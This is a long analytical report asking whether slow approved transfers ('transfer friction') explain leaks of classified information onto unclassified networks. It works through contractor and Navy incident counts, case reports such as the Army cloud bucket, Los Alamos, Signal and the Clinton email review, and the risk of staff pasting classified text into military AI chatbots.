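DCSA officials say about 8,000 facilities hold no classified material, which would leave roughly 4,500 that do. Employees of the 8,000 work with classified material at government sites or other contractors' premises. If all the spills had happened at the other 4,500, the rate would be about 107 per 1,000 facilities. But facilities without classified material also have some spills, because employees can type what they remember into an unclassified e-mail.

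Classified systems are a better denominator in one respect, because most contain information that someone might need to move. However, the information spills onto a different system, and GAO gives no number for contractors' unclassified computers.

The number of crossings would be the most useful denominator for transfer friction, but it is unknown. If we assume for simplicity that every spill came from a crossing, 480 spills would be about one per 1,150 crossings if each of the 5,500 systems had 100 crossings a year, and one per 115 if each had ten. The published figures fit both rates equally well, although the second would suggest very careless transfers.

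### The Navy's two totals for 2008

The Navy's figures are older and harder to interpret. *Classified spillage* (2009), an item in Bill Gertz's Washington Times column, made them public, drawing on an internal Navy report from October 2008 that Gertz had obtained. The Navy recorded 52 incidents in fiscal year 2008 in which classified data ended up on unclassified systems. Of these, 37 were on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, an unclassified network with more than 350,000 computers.

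About half of the 52 incidents involved systems of two organisations, the Pacific Fleet and the Naval Education and Training Command. Their staff might have been careless or under pressure, or the organisations might have had more computers or been better at noticing spills. Gertz doesn't give the number of users for either.

According to the same Navy report, "electronic compromises" averaged 36 a month and incidents were rising. That average comes to 432 a year, over eight times the 52 incidents, so the two figures can hardly be counts of the same thing over the same period.

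The figure of 52 may be the number of incidents, and 432 the number of affected machines. Each incident would then have contaminated about eight computers on average, which is plausible for a misdirected e-mail. Gertz refers to "some 432 'compromised computers'".

Alternatively, 432 may be the number of suspected spills and 52 the number the Navy confirmed, or about one in eight.

Incidents were rising, so the monthly average of 36 might also cover only a recent period. That would explain the gap only if nearly all the year's incidents happened at the end, because two months at that rate would exceed the year's total.

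The rate depends heavily on which figure is right. The 37 incidents on the intranet come to 0.11 per 1,000 computers a year. If all 432 compromises were on the same network, the rate would be 1.2 per 1,000, nearly 12 times as high. If the intranet accounted for the same share of compromises as of incidents, about 71 per cent, that rate would fall to 0.9.

If the 432 were machines, the two rates have different uses. A network manager planning clean-up work would use the higher rate to estimate how many computers are likely to need it. Someone studying transfer friction would use the lower rate, because one person's shortcut should count once, however many computers it contaminated.

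### What the Navy paid for cleaning up

The disputed cost of the cleanup suggests that the Navy was charged for each of 432 compromises rather than each of 52 incidents. EDS, the technology company that built the intranet and repaired its computers, charged $11,800 for each spillage, according to a defence official who spoke anonymously to The Washington Times. The Navy was paying EDS about $5 million a year for this work. At $11,800 each, 432 compromises would come to $5.1 million, and 52 incidents to only $614,000.

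The official thought the price was far too high and argued that replacing a hard drive or a whole laptop would be cheaper. The official said 432 new laptops would cost no more than $600,000 to $650,000, or about $1,400 to $1,500 each. By these figures, the Navy was paying about eight times the replacement cost, rather than the "almost 10 times" in Gertz's column.

Commander Cappy Surette, a Navy spokesman, called the price fair. He said securing the compromised machines could involve one or two laptops or as many as 7,000 computers and the shared systems connected to them. This is a reasonable defence of a flat fee, since the Navy would pay the same for a large spill as for a small one.

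The difficulty is that each way of reading the 432 conflicts with something in the article:

- If EDS charged $11,800 for each of 432 contaminated computers, the $5 million bill makes sense and so does the official's comparison with new laptops. But Surette's argument then fails, because the size of a spill would not justify such a high price for one laptop.
- If EDS charged a flat fee for each of 52 incidents, Surette's argument makes sense. With 432 contaminated computers, the price would be about $1,420 per computer, roughly the cost of a new laptop. But the Navy's bill would then have been about an eighth of what Gertz reported.
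- If there were 432 separate spills and EDS charged a flat fee for each, both the bill and Surette's argument make sense. But the spills would then probably have contaminated far more than 432 computers, so the official's estimate for replacements would be much too low, and the total of 52 incidents would need another explanation.

Surette's upper limit of 7,000 computers contaminated by a single spill is 16 times 432, the total for all of 2008. If 432 was a count of machines, either no spill that year came close to his limit, or the 7,000 included computers that technicians checked and found clean.

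The official's comparison is incomplete in any case, because it leaves out mail servers, backup tapes and labour.

An invented example in the Defense Security Service's magazine shows how these costs can add up. An analyst accidentally scans a Top Secret page with some unclassified documents and e-mails the file to a colleague, and it eventually reaches 20 people. Replacing the destroyed hardware costs over $35,000, and labour could bring the total close to $100,000, or around $5,000 per person.

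The same article puts the cost of classified spills to the government and its contractors at "millions of dollars each year", including lost work. This total is not enough to estimate the number of spills, since five million dollars would cover about 420 at the Navy's cost per spill but only 50 at $100,000 each.

### Increases without numbers

*Preventing CMIs*, the Air Force source, reports a "significant increase" in classified message incidents during 2003 but gives no count for 2002 or 2003. The Air Force used that term at the time for classified content in e-mail on unclassified systems. The commentary comes from Air Mobility Command, which is responsible for military airlift.

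This case would be more useful for assessing the friction account if the numbers were available. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, which gave airlift planners a great deal of urgent work. The commentary warned users not to put sensitive deployment or mobility information in unclassified e-mail and told them to use SIPRNet or a secure fax instead. The warning may well have been a response to people sending such information over the unclassified network because they found it quicker.

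But the war would also have increased e-mail volume, which could have added spills even if no one took shortcuts. The Air Force might also have become better at finding spills. Finally, the commentary refers to users "generating or receiving" such messages. If the sender's base and the recipient's base each recorded the same e-mail, longer distribution lists alone would have raised the count.

The Navy has collected numbers since then. In a Department of Defense message of January 2016, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus complained that users "continue to cause" electronic spillage despite earlier instructions and safeguards. He ordered the Navy, the Marine Corps and the department's central offices to report quarterly on unauthorised disclosures of classified information, including those caused by spills. These reports replaced monthly ones, so the Navy must already have had some regular data.

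The quarterly reports must include the classification level, the number of inquiries completed, the corrective or disciplinary action, and whether each case was wilful, negligent or inadvertent. These reports are better evidence on shortcuts than anything in the 2008 figures. However, they count disclosures, which the message defines as transfers to an unauthorised recipient, so an office could reasonably leave out a spilled Secret file that reached only people who were allowed to see it.

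The message also gave people more reason to keep quiet about spills. Mabus recommended that people responsible for wilful or negligent incidents lose network access for at least five working days the first time, 30 days the second and indefinitely the third. The Navy also extended the deadline for a preliminary inquiry from 72 hours to ten working days, which could move some completed inquiries into a later quarter. A change in the Navy's figures around the start of 2016 would therefore be hard to interpret even if the Navy published them.

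### Why cyber-incident totals do not help

The Department of Defense has a long data series on cyber incidents, but it is not a record of spills. According to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), the organisations that defend the department's networks reported 12,077 incidents from 2015 to 2021. The yearly number fell by about 76 per cent, from 3,880 to 948.

An ordinary spill fits none of the four categories in these totals: intrusions with administrator access, intrusions with ordinary user access, attacks that disrupt a service, and malicious software. Malicious software accounted for almost 98 per cent of the incidents that GAO could classify. Officials attributed the fall in incidents to better technical defences, which might not stop a misdirected e-mail.

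The same audit separately covers breaches of personal information, which more than doubled between 2015 and 2021 while cyber incidents fell. These breaches are not spills of classified information either, although some could count as spills under the Pentagon's wider definition.

The cyber series also shows that a central database can be missing a lot of information even when its use is mandatory. Of the incident reports, 91 per cent lacked the date of discovery and 68 per cent lacked the route by which the incident occurred. The department's manual requires 46 pieces of information about each incident, but the software requires users to enter only 13. If the department ever creates a central record of spills, many entries will probably lack the route unless the software requires it.

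### Whether spills are becoming more common

The usable counts, and the Air Force's unnumbered one, are as follows.

| Organisation and period | Count | Unit | Denominator and yearly rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractors, fiscal 2025 | About 480 | Spills open at some time in the year | Over 12,500 facilities: 38 per 1,000; 5,500 classified systems: 87 per 1,000 | Government offices, the number of new spills, routes, causes |
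| Navy, all systems, fiscal 2008 | 52 | Incidents | None given | Number of users, machines per incident |
| Navy Marine Corps Intranet, fiscal 2008 | 37 | Incidents | 350,000 computers: 0.11 per 1,000 | The Navy's other networks |
| Navy, 2008 | 36 a month, or 432 a year | "Electronic compromises", possibly machines | 350,000 computers: 1.2 per 1,000, if all were on the intranet | A clear definition, the months covered |
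| Air Force, 2003 | "Significant increase" | Classified message incidents | None given | The count itself, the previous year's count |

These counts do not establish a trend, because no organisation in the table has a published count for more than one year. The Air Force reported an increase in 2003 and the Navy reported one in 2008, but neither gave an earlier figure for comparison.

The Navy's 2008 rate also can't be compared directly with the contractors' 2025 rate, because the first is per computer and the second is per facility. The two rates therefore can't show which group had more spills for its size, or whether spills became more common over those 17 years. If the average contractor facility had about 360 unclassified computers, the contractors' 480 spills would give the same rate per computer as the Navy's 37 incidents. With fewer computers per facility, the contractors' rate would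 be higher. If the Navy's figure is taken as 432 instead, the rates would be equal at only 31 computers per facility.

Even one organisation's counts would be hard to compare over time if it changed what it counted as a spill. The Defense Security Service treated viewing classified information on a public website from an unclassified computer as a spill, because the browser stores a copy. It described the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010 and Edward Snowden's of 2013 as largely spills of this kind. An organisation that counted them could have recorded a sharp rise in those years just because its staff were reading the news.

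The number of security reviews has also varied. DCSA completed 49 reviews of contractors in fiscal year 2021, during the pandemic, and 4,634 in fiscal year 2025. If reviewers find spills themselves or prompt companies to report them, the number of recorded spills would have risen over those years even if contractors' employees behaved no differently.

If counting methods stayed consistent, the contractor count would be large enough to show a moderate change. Assuming spills occur independently, a rise from 480 to about 545 would be hard to attribute to chance. The Navy's 52 incidents would have to rise to about 75, an increase of over 40 per cent, to provide equally strong evidence. A single base or company would usually have too few spills in one year to show a change.

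DCSA has the data for a yearly series but does not publish one. Its headquarters officials told GAO that they do not compile an annual report on trends, although they brief industry on common problems. In nine of GAO's 12 focus groups, DCSA's regional staff wanted better or more timely trend analysis. One said it was very difficult to get any trend data out of the current system, which DCSA is replacing.

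Other organisations may have longer records. Yearly figures might have come up at the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, where officials and contractors discuss the rules. The totals above don't cover the Army or the defence ministries of Australia, Britain and Canada, which may have their own counts. The Navy's quarterly reports, though, would be especially valuable for studying transfer friction. They separate wilful and negligent cases from inadvertent ones, so they could show whether disclosures involving deliberate shortcuts had increased while innocent mistakes stayed the same.

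## Case reports of how the material crossed

None of these totals shows how or why the information travelled. The only public evidence on that comes from a small number of individual cases, described in varying detail by auditors, journalists and a security company. A case supports the friction account only if someone moving information to the low side knew it needed a review and skipped the review because of the time or trouble. No published case clearly meets all these conditions.

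### Eight routes onto an unclassified network

| Route | Is anyone moving information between networks? | Could transfer friction be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| File carried on removable media | Yes | Yes, if the person was avoiding the review |
| Scanned paper document | Yes, from classified paper to an unclassified network | Yes, but the person may just have used the wrong scanner |
| Attachment with unnoticed classified content | Only if the file came from the high side | Only if the person skipped a review that would have found the content |
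| Text typed from memory | Sometimes | Yes, if the person typed it to avoid a transfer, but not if they forgot it was secret |
| Wrong or missing markings | Not necessarily | Rarely, because the person believes the material is unclassified |
| Facts classified only in combination | Not necessarily | Rarely, because each fact is harmless alone |
| Information classified after it was sent | No | No |
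| Filter that failed | Yes, by the approved route | No, because the person accepted the delay |

The routes can overlap, for example when somebody puts a wrongly marked file on a flash drive. E-mail is the most common channel for spills, but it is not on the list because it is often only the last stage of another route, such as when it carries a scan, a downloaded file or a typed sentence.

### Files and paper carried across

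The October 2008 Navy report obtained by The Washington Times includes three incidents with identifiable routes. In July a user typed classified information into a document on an unclassified network, which the Navy called "key boarding". In September someone used a flash drive to transfer classified data from a secret network to an unclassified one. In October a Navy official scanned a classified document onto an unclassified network and e-mailed it to others. The October incident apparently happened after the fiscal year ended, so the Navy's total of 52 would not include it.

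The flash drive is the clearest crossing in any published case. Whoever used it was moving data between networks and, unless a reviewer had made a mistake, was bypassing the approved transfer process. But the newspaper did not report a motive or a deadline, or estimate how long an approved transfer would have taken. The user may also have believed that the file was unclassified. The official with the scanner has less of an excuse, since classified paper normally has its level printed on every page. He may have been careless, or he may have wanted colleagues without a secure terminal to have the document that day.

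UpGuard's *Black Box, Red Disk* (2017) describes a much larger exposure. On 27 September 2017, Chris Vickery, a researcher at the company, found an Amazon cloud storage folder, or "bucket", that anyone with the web address could open. The address contained "inscom", the abbreviation for the US Army Intelligence and Security Command. Vickery could see 47 files and folders and download three of them. The largest was a virtual machine, a complete copy of a computer that can run inside another one. Parts of its disk were marked Top Secret and NOFORN, which bars sharing even with allied governments. It also held scrambled passwords and the private keys of administrators at Invertix, a defunct defence contractor. UpGuard told the command, which closed the bucket immediately.

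UpGuard blamed "process errors" and a lack of procedures, but it inferred this from the contents of the bucket, and it sells products that look for such errors. Its account does not establish who uploaded the files, when, or how long they were public. Most of the data on the disk was inaccessible without a connection to Pentagon systems, so the markings are better evidence of the machine's purpose than of what a stranger could have read.

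Transfer friction may have contributed to this case. The 2006 procedure for contractors allowed only five file types to leave a classified system, and a virtual machine was not one of them, so anyone who wanted to share this one from such a system would have had no approved way to do it. But a contractor might equally have built it on an unclassified computer. In that case no file crossed, and the problem was the virtual machine's contents and the bucket's settings.

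The bucket is also the closest published example of a failed technical control, although the control was an access setting rather than a filter between networks. Agencies do not appear to have published any case in which a guard passed a classified file it should have blocked.

### Messages and documents written on the low side

The fullest official account of a single spill is in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (July 2019). It concerns a company the audit calls Contractor C, which worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, an agency that works to counter weapons of mass destruction. The published version has many passages blacked out, including the subject of the classified information.

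In November 2016 an employee of the company wrote a monthly status report for the agency, as the contract required. Employees had concerns, apparently about its contents, but the author still sent it to at least two colleagues. One of them forwarded it to another employee, who forwarded it again. When the report reached the agency's representative for the contract, the agency found that it contained classified information. By then copies were on the company's internal network, in a commercial cloud and on a webmail server.

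The agency began an inquiry on 28 November and finished it in December. The investigator found the employees negligent and concluded that the spill was under control. He recommended further cleaning of only some of the affected systems and advised the agency not to contact one of the parties, whose identity is blacked out but who was possibly the webmail provider. DCSA's guidance told contractors not to notify uncleared companies, presumably because they would then learn that they were holding secrets.

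The agency's representative e-mailed the contractor about the incident in February 2017, but nobody checked whether the company had cleaned its systems. Agency officials assumed the contractor would tell DCSA, but it did not. The classified information stayed on the cloud and the webmail server for almost two years, until the auditors followed up in September 2018. In October they confirmed that the company had finished part of the cleanup, but another part was still unfinished in February 2019.

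The agency noticed the spill within weeks. Nearly all of the delay came afterwards, from confusion over who was responsible. DCSA, which relies on reports to count contractors' spills, first heard of this one in October 2018 and might never have heard of it without the audit.

The report went out even though employees had doubts, which is the important detail for the friction account. The approved procedure was to have someone compare the text with the classification guide before sending it. That might have taken an hour or a week, and the published audit gives no estimate. The monthly report had a due date, but nothing in the audit suggests that the author was rushing to meet it. He may have thought the risk was small, or he may not have known whom to ask.

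The 2007 Los Alamos e-mail case involved more senior people. Fox News, citing an unnamed Washington aide, reported that Harold Smith, a consultant to the board of the company running the nuclear weapons laboratory, e-mailed highly classified weapons information without encryption to several board members, who forwarded it to others. *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data* (Vaas, 2007) dates the e-mails to 19 January and notes that the incident ranked among the most serious threats to national security interests or critical Department of Energy assets.

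According to the aide, a team from Lawrence Livermore flew across California and recovered the laptops within six hours, and officials assured lawmakers that the e-mails had caused no damage. Time's *Anger Over Nuclear Secrets Leak* described it as unclear how much material remained on servers along the way. The public learned of the incident only in June, from a letter by Congressmen John Dingell and Bart Stupak. They complained that nobody had informed Congress, according to UPI's *Security breach at Los Alamos* (2007).

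These accounts do not establish who noticed the e-mail or whether Smith knew the information was classified. If he did, the approved route could have been slow. Members of a company's board rarely work in the same building, so each would have needed a secure terminal, or Smith would have had to wait for a meeting. Secure messages also take effort to receive, so the total burden grows with the number of recipients.

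On 15 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send a group chat details of air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) puts the start of the strikes at about 13:45 Eastern time, roughly two hours after the message. According to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*, he sent the number of manned aircraft and their strike times from a personal phone. The leak became public because somebody had added the editor of The Atlantic to the chat by mistake.

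Defense One (2025) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that Hegseth broke an instruction against using personal devices for official business and unapproved apps for nonpublic information. It is less clear, and disputed, whether this was also a spill. The finding refers to "nonpublic" information, and Hegseth maintained that the details were safe to declassify.

Friction is a plausible but unproven motive. A defence secretary has staff and secure communications close at hand, so he could have sent the message properly more easily than a junior officer could. But it would have been harder to get every other member of the chat to a secure terminal two hours before an attack.

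### Information that nobody recognised as classified

In all these cases somebody could in principle have known that the information was secret. But in *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage*, Starrs, a manager at the records company Iron Mountain, claims that most spills involve information that was unclassified when written and became classified later, for example because of world events. The originator then has to tell everyone who holds a copy. If Starrs is right, most spills have nothing to do with transfer friction, because the senders broke no rule and had nothing to avoid.

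But Starrs has no data for the claim, and his company sells the remedy he proposes, records management. Sheldon, the Air Force officer who blamed people for forgetting that familiar data is sensitive, had no figures either. The two explanations can't both account for most spills, and neither fits the Navy's flash drive or the status report especially well.

Spills caused by combining information are even harder to spot. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) explains that an original classification authority can decide that several pieces of controlled unclassified information are classified when put together. A planner who copies a unit's name from one unclassified document, a date from a second and a port from a third could therefore cause a spill without using a classified network. Slow transfers would not be the cause of such a spill,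 so speeding them up would not prevent it.

### Classified text in AI tools

Generative AI makes it easier to combine information, because people use it to bring many documents together. The Pentagon's platform for this, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had attracted more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The platform may hold controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. The department told Congress that nine writers at an Army corps used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Nobody has reported a spill from that work, but an operations order does gather units, dates and places in one document.

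Another risk is that people type or paste classified text into the tool. The Department of the Air Force banned this on NIPRGPT, an earlier chatbot on the unclassified network. NIPRGPT had 700,000 users before it closed in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. No defence agency appears to have published a case of someone breaking such a ban.

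The lack of published cases is weak evidence that users don't enter classified material into chatbots. If one GenAI.mil user in 10,000 did so each year, there would be 170 spills, about a third of the contractors' total for 2025. Many could go unnoticed, because a prompt to a chatbot may have no human reader except its author. A misdirected e-mail reaches people who may recognise the classified material, as the threat reduction agency did with the status report.

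The nearest documented case was at a civilian agency and involved nothing classified. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* relays Politico's report that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Automated alerts went off, and his department held an internal review in August but published no result. Most of the department's staff could not use ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception, which his agency described as authorised and temporary. The approval process therefore did not stop the upload. The alerts are encouraging, though software might be much worse at recognising a secret that somebody had retyped in their own words.

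Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that convenience is the danger because people get used to pasting things into a tool that is always open and gradually become less disciplined. This is almost the reverse of the friction account, because it blames an unclassified network for being too easy to use, not an approved transfer for being too slow.

If convenience is to blame, a faster review may change little, and staff instead need an equally good tool on the classified side. Some staff already have classified AI tools. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from an association for special operations forces, notes that AI tools at several classification levels existed before GenAI.mil, and that the Army's CamoGPT can process classified information. Someone with access to such a tool would have less reason to move classified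 material to an unclassified network, unless the unclassified tool was noticeably better.

### Friction against ignorance and carelessness

Of the classified spills described here, only the status report has a published official finding about the sender's conduct. That finding was negligence, but friction may still have been a reason for it. An employee who has doubts about a document and sends it anyway is negligent whether he wanted to avoid a week's wait for review or simply didn't bother to ask. The investigator could therefore decide whether the sender was at fault without finding out how long a review would have taken.

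Ignorance could explain the Navy's typed document and the Los Alamos e-mail, if the writers did not realise that the material was classified. It is a poor explanation for the status report, because employees had doubts. Bad marking is not clearly to blame in any of these cases, and the Army's virtual machine had prominent markings. Bad marking may not be rare, though, because an office can correct a wrongly marked paragraph without anyone outside hearing of it.

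The best evidence for friction comes from a study of rule-breaking in general. After the Signal affair, the inspector general's office reviewed seven of its own reports, published from 2021 to 2024. One found that when the department moved to maximum telework during the COVID-19 pandemic, some staff used unauthorised video-conferencing apps and their own laptops and phones to get their work done. The report attributed this to parts of the department being unprepared, which left staff without a workable approved channel.

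This supports half of the friction claim, that people use unapproved channels when the approved ones are inadequate. It doesn't show that classified information spilled as a result, since much of what they discussed may have been routine.

The department's rules specifically prohibit using outside messaging services for convenience, which suggests the department knew people would be tempted to. The inspector general recommended that the department provide tools for sharing information inside and outside the department, at various classification levels and on mobile devices. The acting chief information officer accepted that recommendation but rejected another, to add the risks of outside messaging services to annual cyber training. His position makes sense if people use these services because they lack a good alternative, but much less sense if they use them because they don't understand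 the danger.

### Why published cases cannot give shares by cause

A spill usually becomes public because someone outside the responsible office has a reason to publicise it. A newspaper obtained the Navy's report, auditors investigated the contractor, and two congressmen wrote a letter about Los Alamos. An outside researcher found the Army's bucket, and The Atlantic's editor was in the Signal chat. A clerk who types one Secret figure into an e-mail to a cleared colleague attracts no such attention.

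Publicity also depends on timing. Computerworld's *Los Alamos confirms email security holes* describes an earlier incident in which laboratory staff sent classified e-mails over a nonsecure system. The laboratory confirmed it less than two weeks after announcing that two disks of weapons data were missing, when reporters were already paying attention. The 2007 e-mails likewise followed a scandal over weapons documents that police had found in a trailer park. Both incidents might have gone unreported at a laboratory without recent security problems.

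An invented example shows how badly this can distort the shares. Suppose there are 1,000 spills, of which 900 are small and 100 are large or embarrassing. Friction causes 20 per cent of the small ones and 50 per cent of the large ones, so it causes 23 per cent of all spills. If 1 per cent of the small spills and half of the large ones become public, there are 59 published cases, and friction caused about 27 of them, or 45 per cent. If friction instead causes only 5 per cent of the large spills, its true share is 18.5 per cent, but its share of the published cases is about 7 per cent. The published share can be far too high or far too low, and a reader who sees only the 59 cases can't tell which.

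The newspaper's account apparently gives dates for only two of the Navy's 52 incidents. It also mentions "several transfers" of classified documents without giving details. Whoever chose the examples may have picked the most typical or the most alarming.

A systematic survey would avoid this problem. In 2025 the inspector general recommended one that would cover the whole department and measure how much staff use outside messaging services for official business. The office of the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security agreed only to a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a future data request.

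## Searches of unclassified systems and evidence of unreported spills

A search of stored messages avoids this distortion because it doesn't depend on anybody having noticed, reported or publicised a spill. Investigators read a set of mailboxes and count the messages that contain classified information, so the detection and reporting shares in the formula for reported spills no longer reduce the count. Investigators can still undercount by missing messages, but they can estimate how many they missed by searching twice.

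A search misses anything that users moved by disc or permanently deleted. It is also slow and expensive, which may be why agencies have published so few. The largest public example is the review of Hillary Clinton's e-mail. She used a private server for official business as Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013, and in December 2014 she gave the State Department about 30,000 work-related messages. The review is relevant here for the number of spills that reviewers found in the messages they read.

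### Counting spills in one official's mail

The first published count came in July 2015, when the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community and the Department of State reported finding classified intelligence in four messages from a "limited sample" of 40 (*Statement from the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, 2015). The intelligence was already classified when the messages were written, but none of the four had classification markings. At the same rate, the whole set of 30,000 messages would include 3,000 with spilled intelligence. But even if the sample was random, four in 40 is consistent with any true rate from about 3 to 24 per cent.

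The FBI then read all 30,000. It sent each message that might be classified to the agency that probably owned the information, and that agency decided whether the information had been classified at the time. Comey (2016) reported in *Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey on the Investigation of Secretary* that 110 messages in 52 e-mail chains contained classified information when sent or received. Eight chains were Top Secret, 36 Secret and eight Confidential. The 110 messages were 0.37 per cent of the total.

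At that rate, the chance of finding four or more in a random sample of 40 is less than one in 50,000. The inspectors probably chose messages that looked sensitive, so their 10 per cent figure doesn't apply to the rest of the mailbox.

The FBI also recovered several thousand work messages that were missing from the 30,000. Some were on old devices or in fragments on a retired server, and others were in the government accounts of people Clinton had written to. Agencies judged that three of these messages had been classified when sent.

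A later FBI memorandum gives a total of 81 chains that were classified when sent, 68 of which were still classified. The three additional messages can account for very little of the increase from 52, so agencies had probably sent the FBI more classification decisions in the meantime.

The State Department finished its own security review in 2019. It found 588 violations, according to PBS, and held 38 people responsible for 91 of them. It could not assign the other 497 to anyone.

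| Search | Messages examined | Result | When the information was classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, 2015 | 40 | 4 messages | When written |
| FBI, July 2016 | About 30,000 | 110 messages in 52 chains | When sent or received |
| FBI, July 2016 | The same 30,000 | About 2,000 more messages | Later |
| FBI, recovered messages | Several thousand | 3 messages | When sent or received |
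| FBI, later memorandum | All those available to it | 81 chains | When sent |
| State Department, 2019 | About 33,000 | 588 violations | "Then or now" |

Email chains are a better unit than individual messages for measuring transfer friction, because a reply that repeats a classified paragraph doesn't reflect a new decision to move it. The State Department counted violations instead, so it could have counted three if three people forwarded the same paragraph.

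The 497 unassigned violations also show the drawback of searching late. The Washington Examiner's *State Department finds violations by 38 people in Clinton emails review* reports that the inquiry took 36 months. The Western Journal's *38 People Cited for Violations After State Department Investigates Hillary Clinton Emails*, an article in a partisan outlet, relays the department's account that some e-mails were missing, many people did not respond or could not be reached, and interviews took place five to nine years after the messages. Someone asked in 2018 about an e-mail from 2010 is unlikely to remember how long the secure alternative would have taken. A late search can therefore count spills well enough but is poor at establishing why they happened.

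### Information classified later

The FBI's count of 110 excludes about 2,000 messages that agencies "up-classified" to Confidential after they were sent. Including these would raise the rate from 0.37 per cent to 7 per cent. But the senders can't have been avoiding a slow transfer, because the information was not classified when they sent it.

About 95 per cent of these messages contained information classified after it was written, which gives some support to Starrs's claim that most spills are of this kind. But the mailbox received unusual scrutiny because the State Department was preparing to publish it under the Freedom of Information Act. In a letter to Congress, the State Department (2019) said it had completed this review in September 2018 and had referred the documents it classified under section 1.7(d) of Executive Order 13526 for security review. That section allows an agency to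 classify information after somebody has requested its release. Most office e-mail never goes through such a review, so the proportion would probably be much lower elsewhere.

The department's 588 violations can't be split the same way, because the published total combines information classified "then or now". That total is still far below the 2,110 messages in the FBI's two categories, so the department evidently did not count every message classified later as a violation.

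### Disputes over what was classified

Reviewers also disagreed about individual messages. *Potential Issues Identified by the Office of the Inspector General* (Linick and McCullough, 2015) contains correspondence about the first 296 messages that the State Department published. The department's disclosure staff had proposed withholding five passages as classified. After its lawyers reviewed them, the department withheld four as privileged internal discussion instead. The number of passages withheld as classified would have fallen from five to one, although readers still could not see any of the five.

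Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, defended the process, replying that the bureau with the relevant expertise had chosen the privilege exemption for some material and that the Department of Defense had declined to upgrade another document. Senator Grassley's office (2019) later relayed an allegation that officials had deliberately changed classification decisions to protect Clinton. The two inspectors general wanted experts from other agencies to settle doubtful cases, because information that the department considered harmless might have come from an intelligence agency. By mid-July 2015, intelligence officials had confirmed that several of the Clinton e-mails under review contained classified intelligence, and the department had already published at least one of these on its website.

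Disagreements like these affect any search. If a foreign minister tells a diplomat something that an intelligence agency has learned secretly, the diplomat's agency and the intelligence agency could reasonably disagree about whether the diplomat's e-mail about it is classified. Search results would be more informative if they included both the number of messages that every reviewer considered classified and the number that at least one did.

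Investigators had to read the messages because, as Comey noted, only a very small number of the classified ones had any markings. Software that looked for the word "Secret" would have missed nearly all of them. An organisation that relies on such software could therefore miss most of the spills in a mailbox.

### How typical the mailbox was

The rate of one in 270 is a poor estimate for an ordinary office because a Secretary of State receives far more sensitive information than most officials. Clinton's lawyers had also selected the messages, using headers and search terms to separate work from personal mail, and they missed some work messages.

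A large number of the classified chains on Clinton's private server probably also passed through the State Department's unclassified system, so the count is still relevant to spillage on government networks. Many of the people who wrote to her were department employees, and messages from official accounts went through that system before reaching her server. The people who started the classified chains included civil servants, Foreign Service officers and presidential appointees, according to the FBI memorandum quoted by Vice. The published counts don't give the number of chains that passed through the department's system.

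The department's report similarly found that using a private system did not necessarily make people more likely to send classified information over unclassified systems, according to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Hillary Clinton claims she could beat Trump 'again'*. Once the information was on the server, however, a compromise was more likely because the server lacked the department's monitoring and intrusion detection, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The search therefore measured the habits of Clinton's correspondents as well as her own, though only in messages that reached her.

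The search of Hillary Clinton's email suggests that incident counts can miss many spills. Four years of her email contained 52 chains with information that was classified at the time, the same as the number of incidents the Navy recorded on all its systems in fiscal year 2008. Apparently nobody reported the chains as spills when they were sent, and Clinton told the FBI that she could not recall anyone raising concerns with her.

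Few people in the Navy would have had mail as sensitive as Clinton's, which contained an average of 13 such chains a year. But if one in 1,000 of the 350,000 computers on the Navy's intranet had belonged to someone whose mail contained that many, there would have been about 4,550 spills a year, compared with the 37 incidents recorded on that network.

### Whether speed was the reason

The investigations also produced direct evidence for the friction account. The Foreign Policy Association quotes an official, whose name the FBI redacted, as saying that the right method was whichever spread the message fastest. He conceded that information from other agencies was "technically probably classified" but said "you can't do business that way".

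This remark is closer to an admission of avoiding a slow transfer than anything in the individual cases published elsewhere. The official knew the material was probably classified and put speed first. But he was describing a general practice, so his remark can't be matched to any of the 52 chains. His word "technically" also suggests he thought some of the information didn't deserve its classification, and a faster secure system might not have changed that view.

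The timing of the messages offers weaker support. According to an article on RallyPoint, a social network for military personnel, the Justice Department's inspector general found that many were sent late at night or at weekends, when officials at home would usually have had to travel to a secure terminal. But they would also have been tired, and without a comparison with the timing of their unclassified mail, the pattern may simply reflect the hours senior officials work.

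A letter from Senator Grassley's office quotes the State Department's finding that some officials "deliberately transmitted" classified information by unclassified e-mail. The department also found no persuasive evidence of systemic, deliberate mishandling, and concluded that the people it interviewed had by and large done their best to follow the rules. These findings are consistent if only a few people sent classified information deliberately. The published counts do not divide the 91 attributed violations into deliberate and accidental ones, a breakdown that would have been the most useful figure for the friction account.

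### Incidents that people noticed but did not report

A mailbox search can't show whether unrecorded spills went unnoticed or were noticed but not reported. The best account of people failing to report what they noticed concerns a deliberate leaker, Airman First Class Jack Teixeira, a computer technician at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He posted classified intelligence on Discord, a chat platform, before his arrest in April 2023.

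The Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four warning incidents:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence that he did not need for his job. His supervisor was told, but nobody wrote it down.
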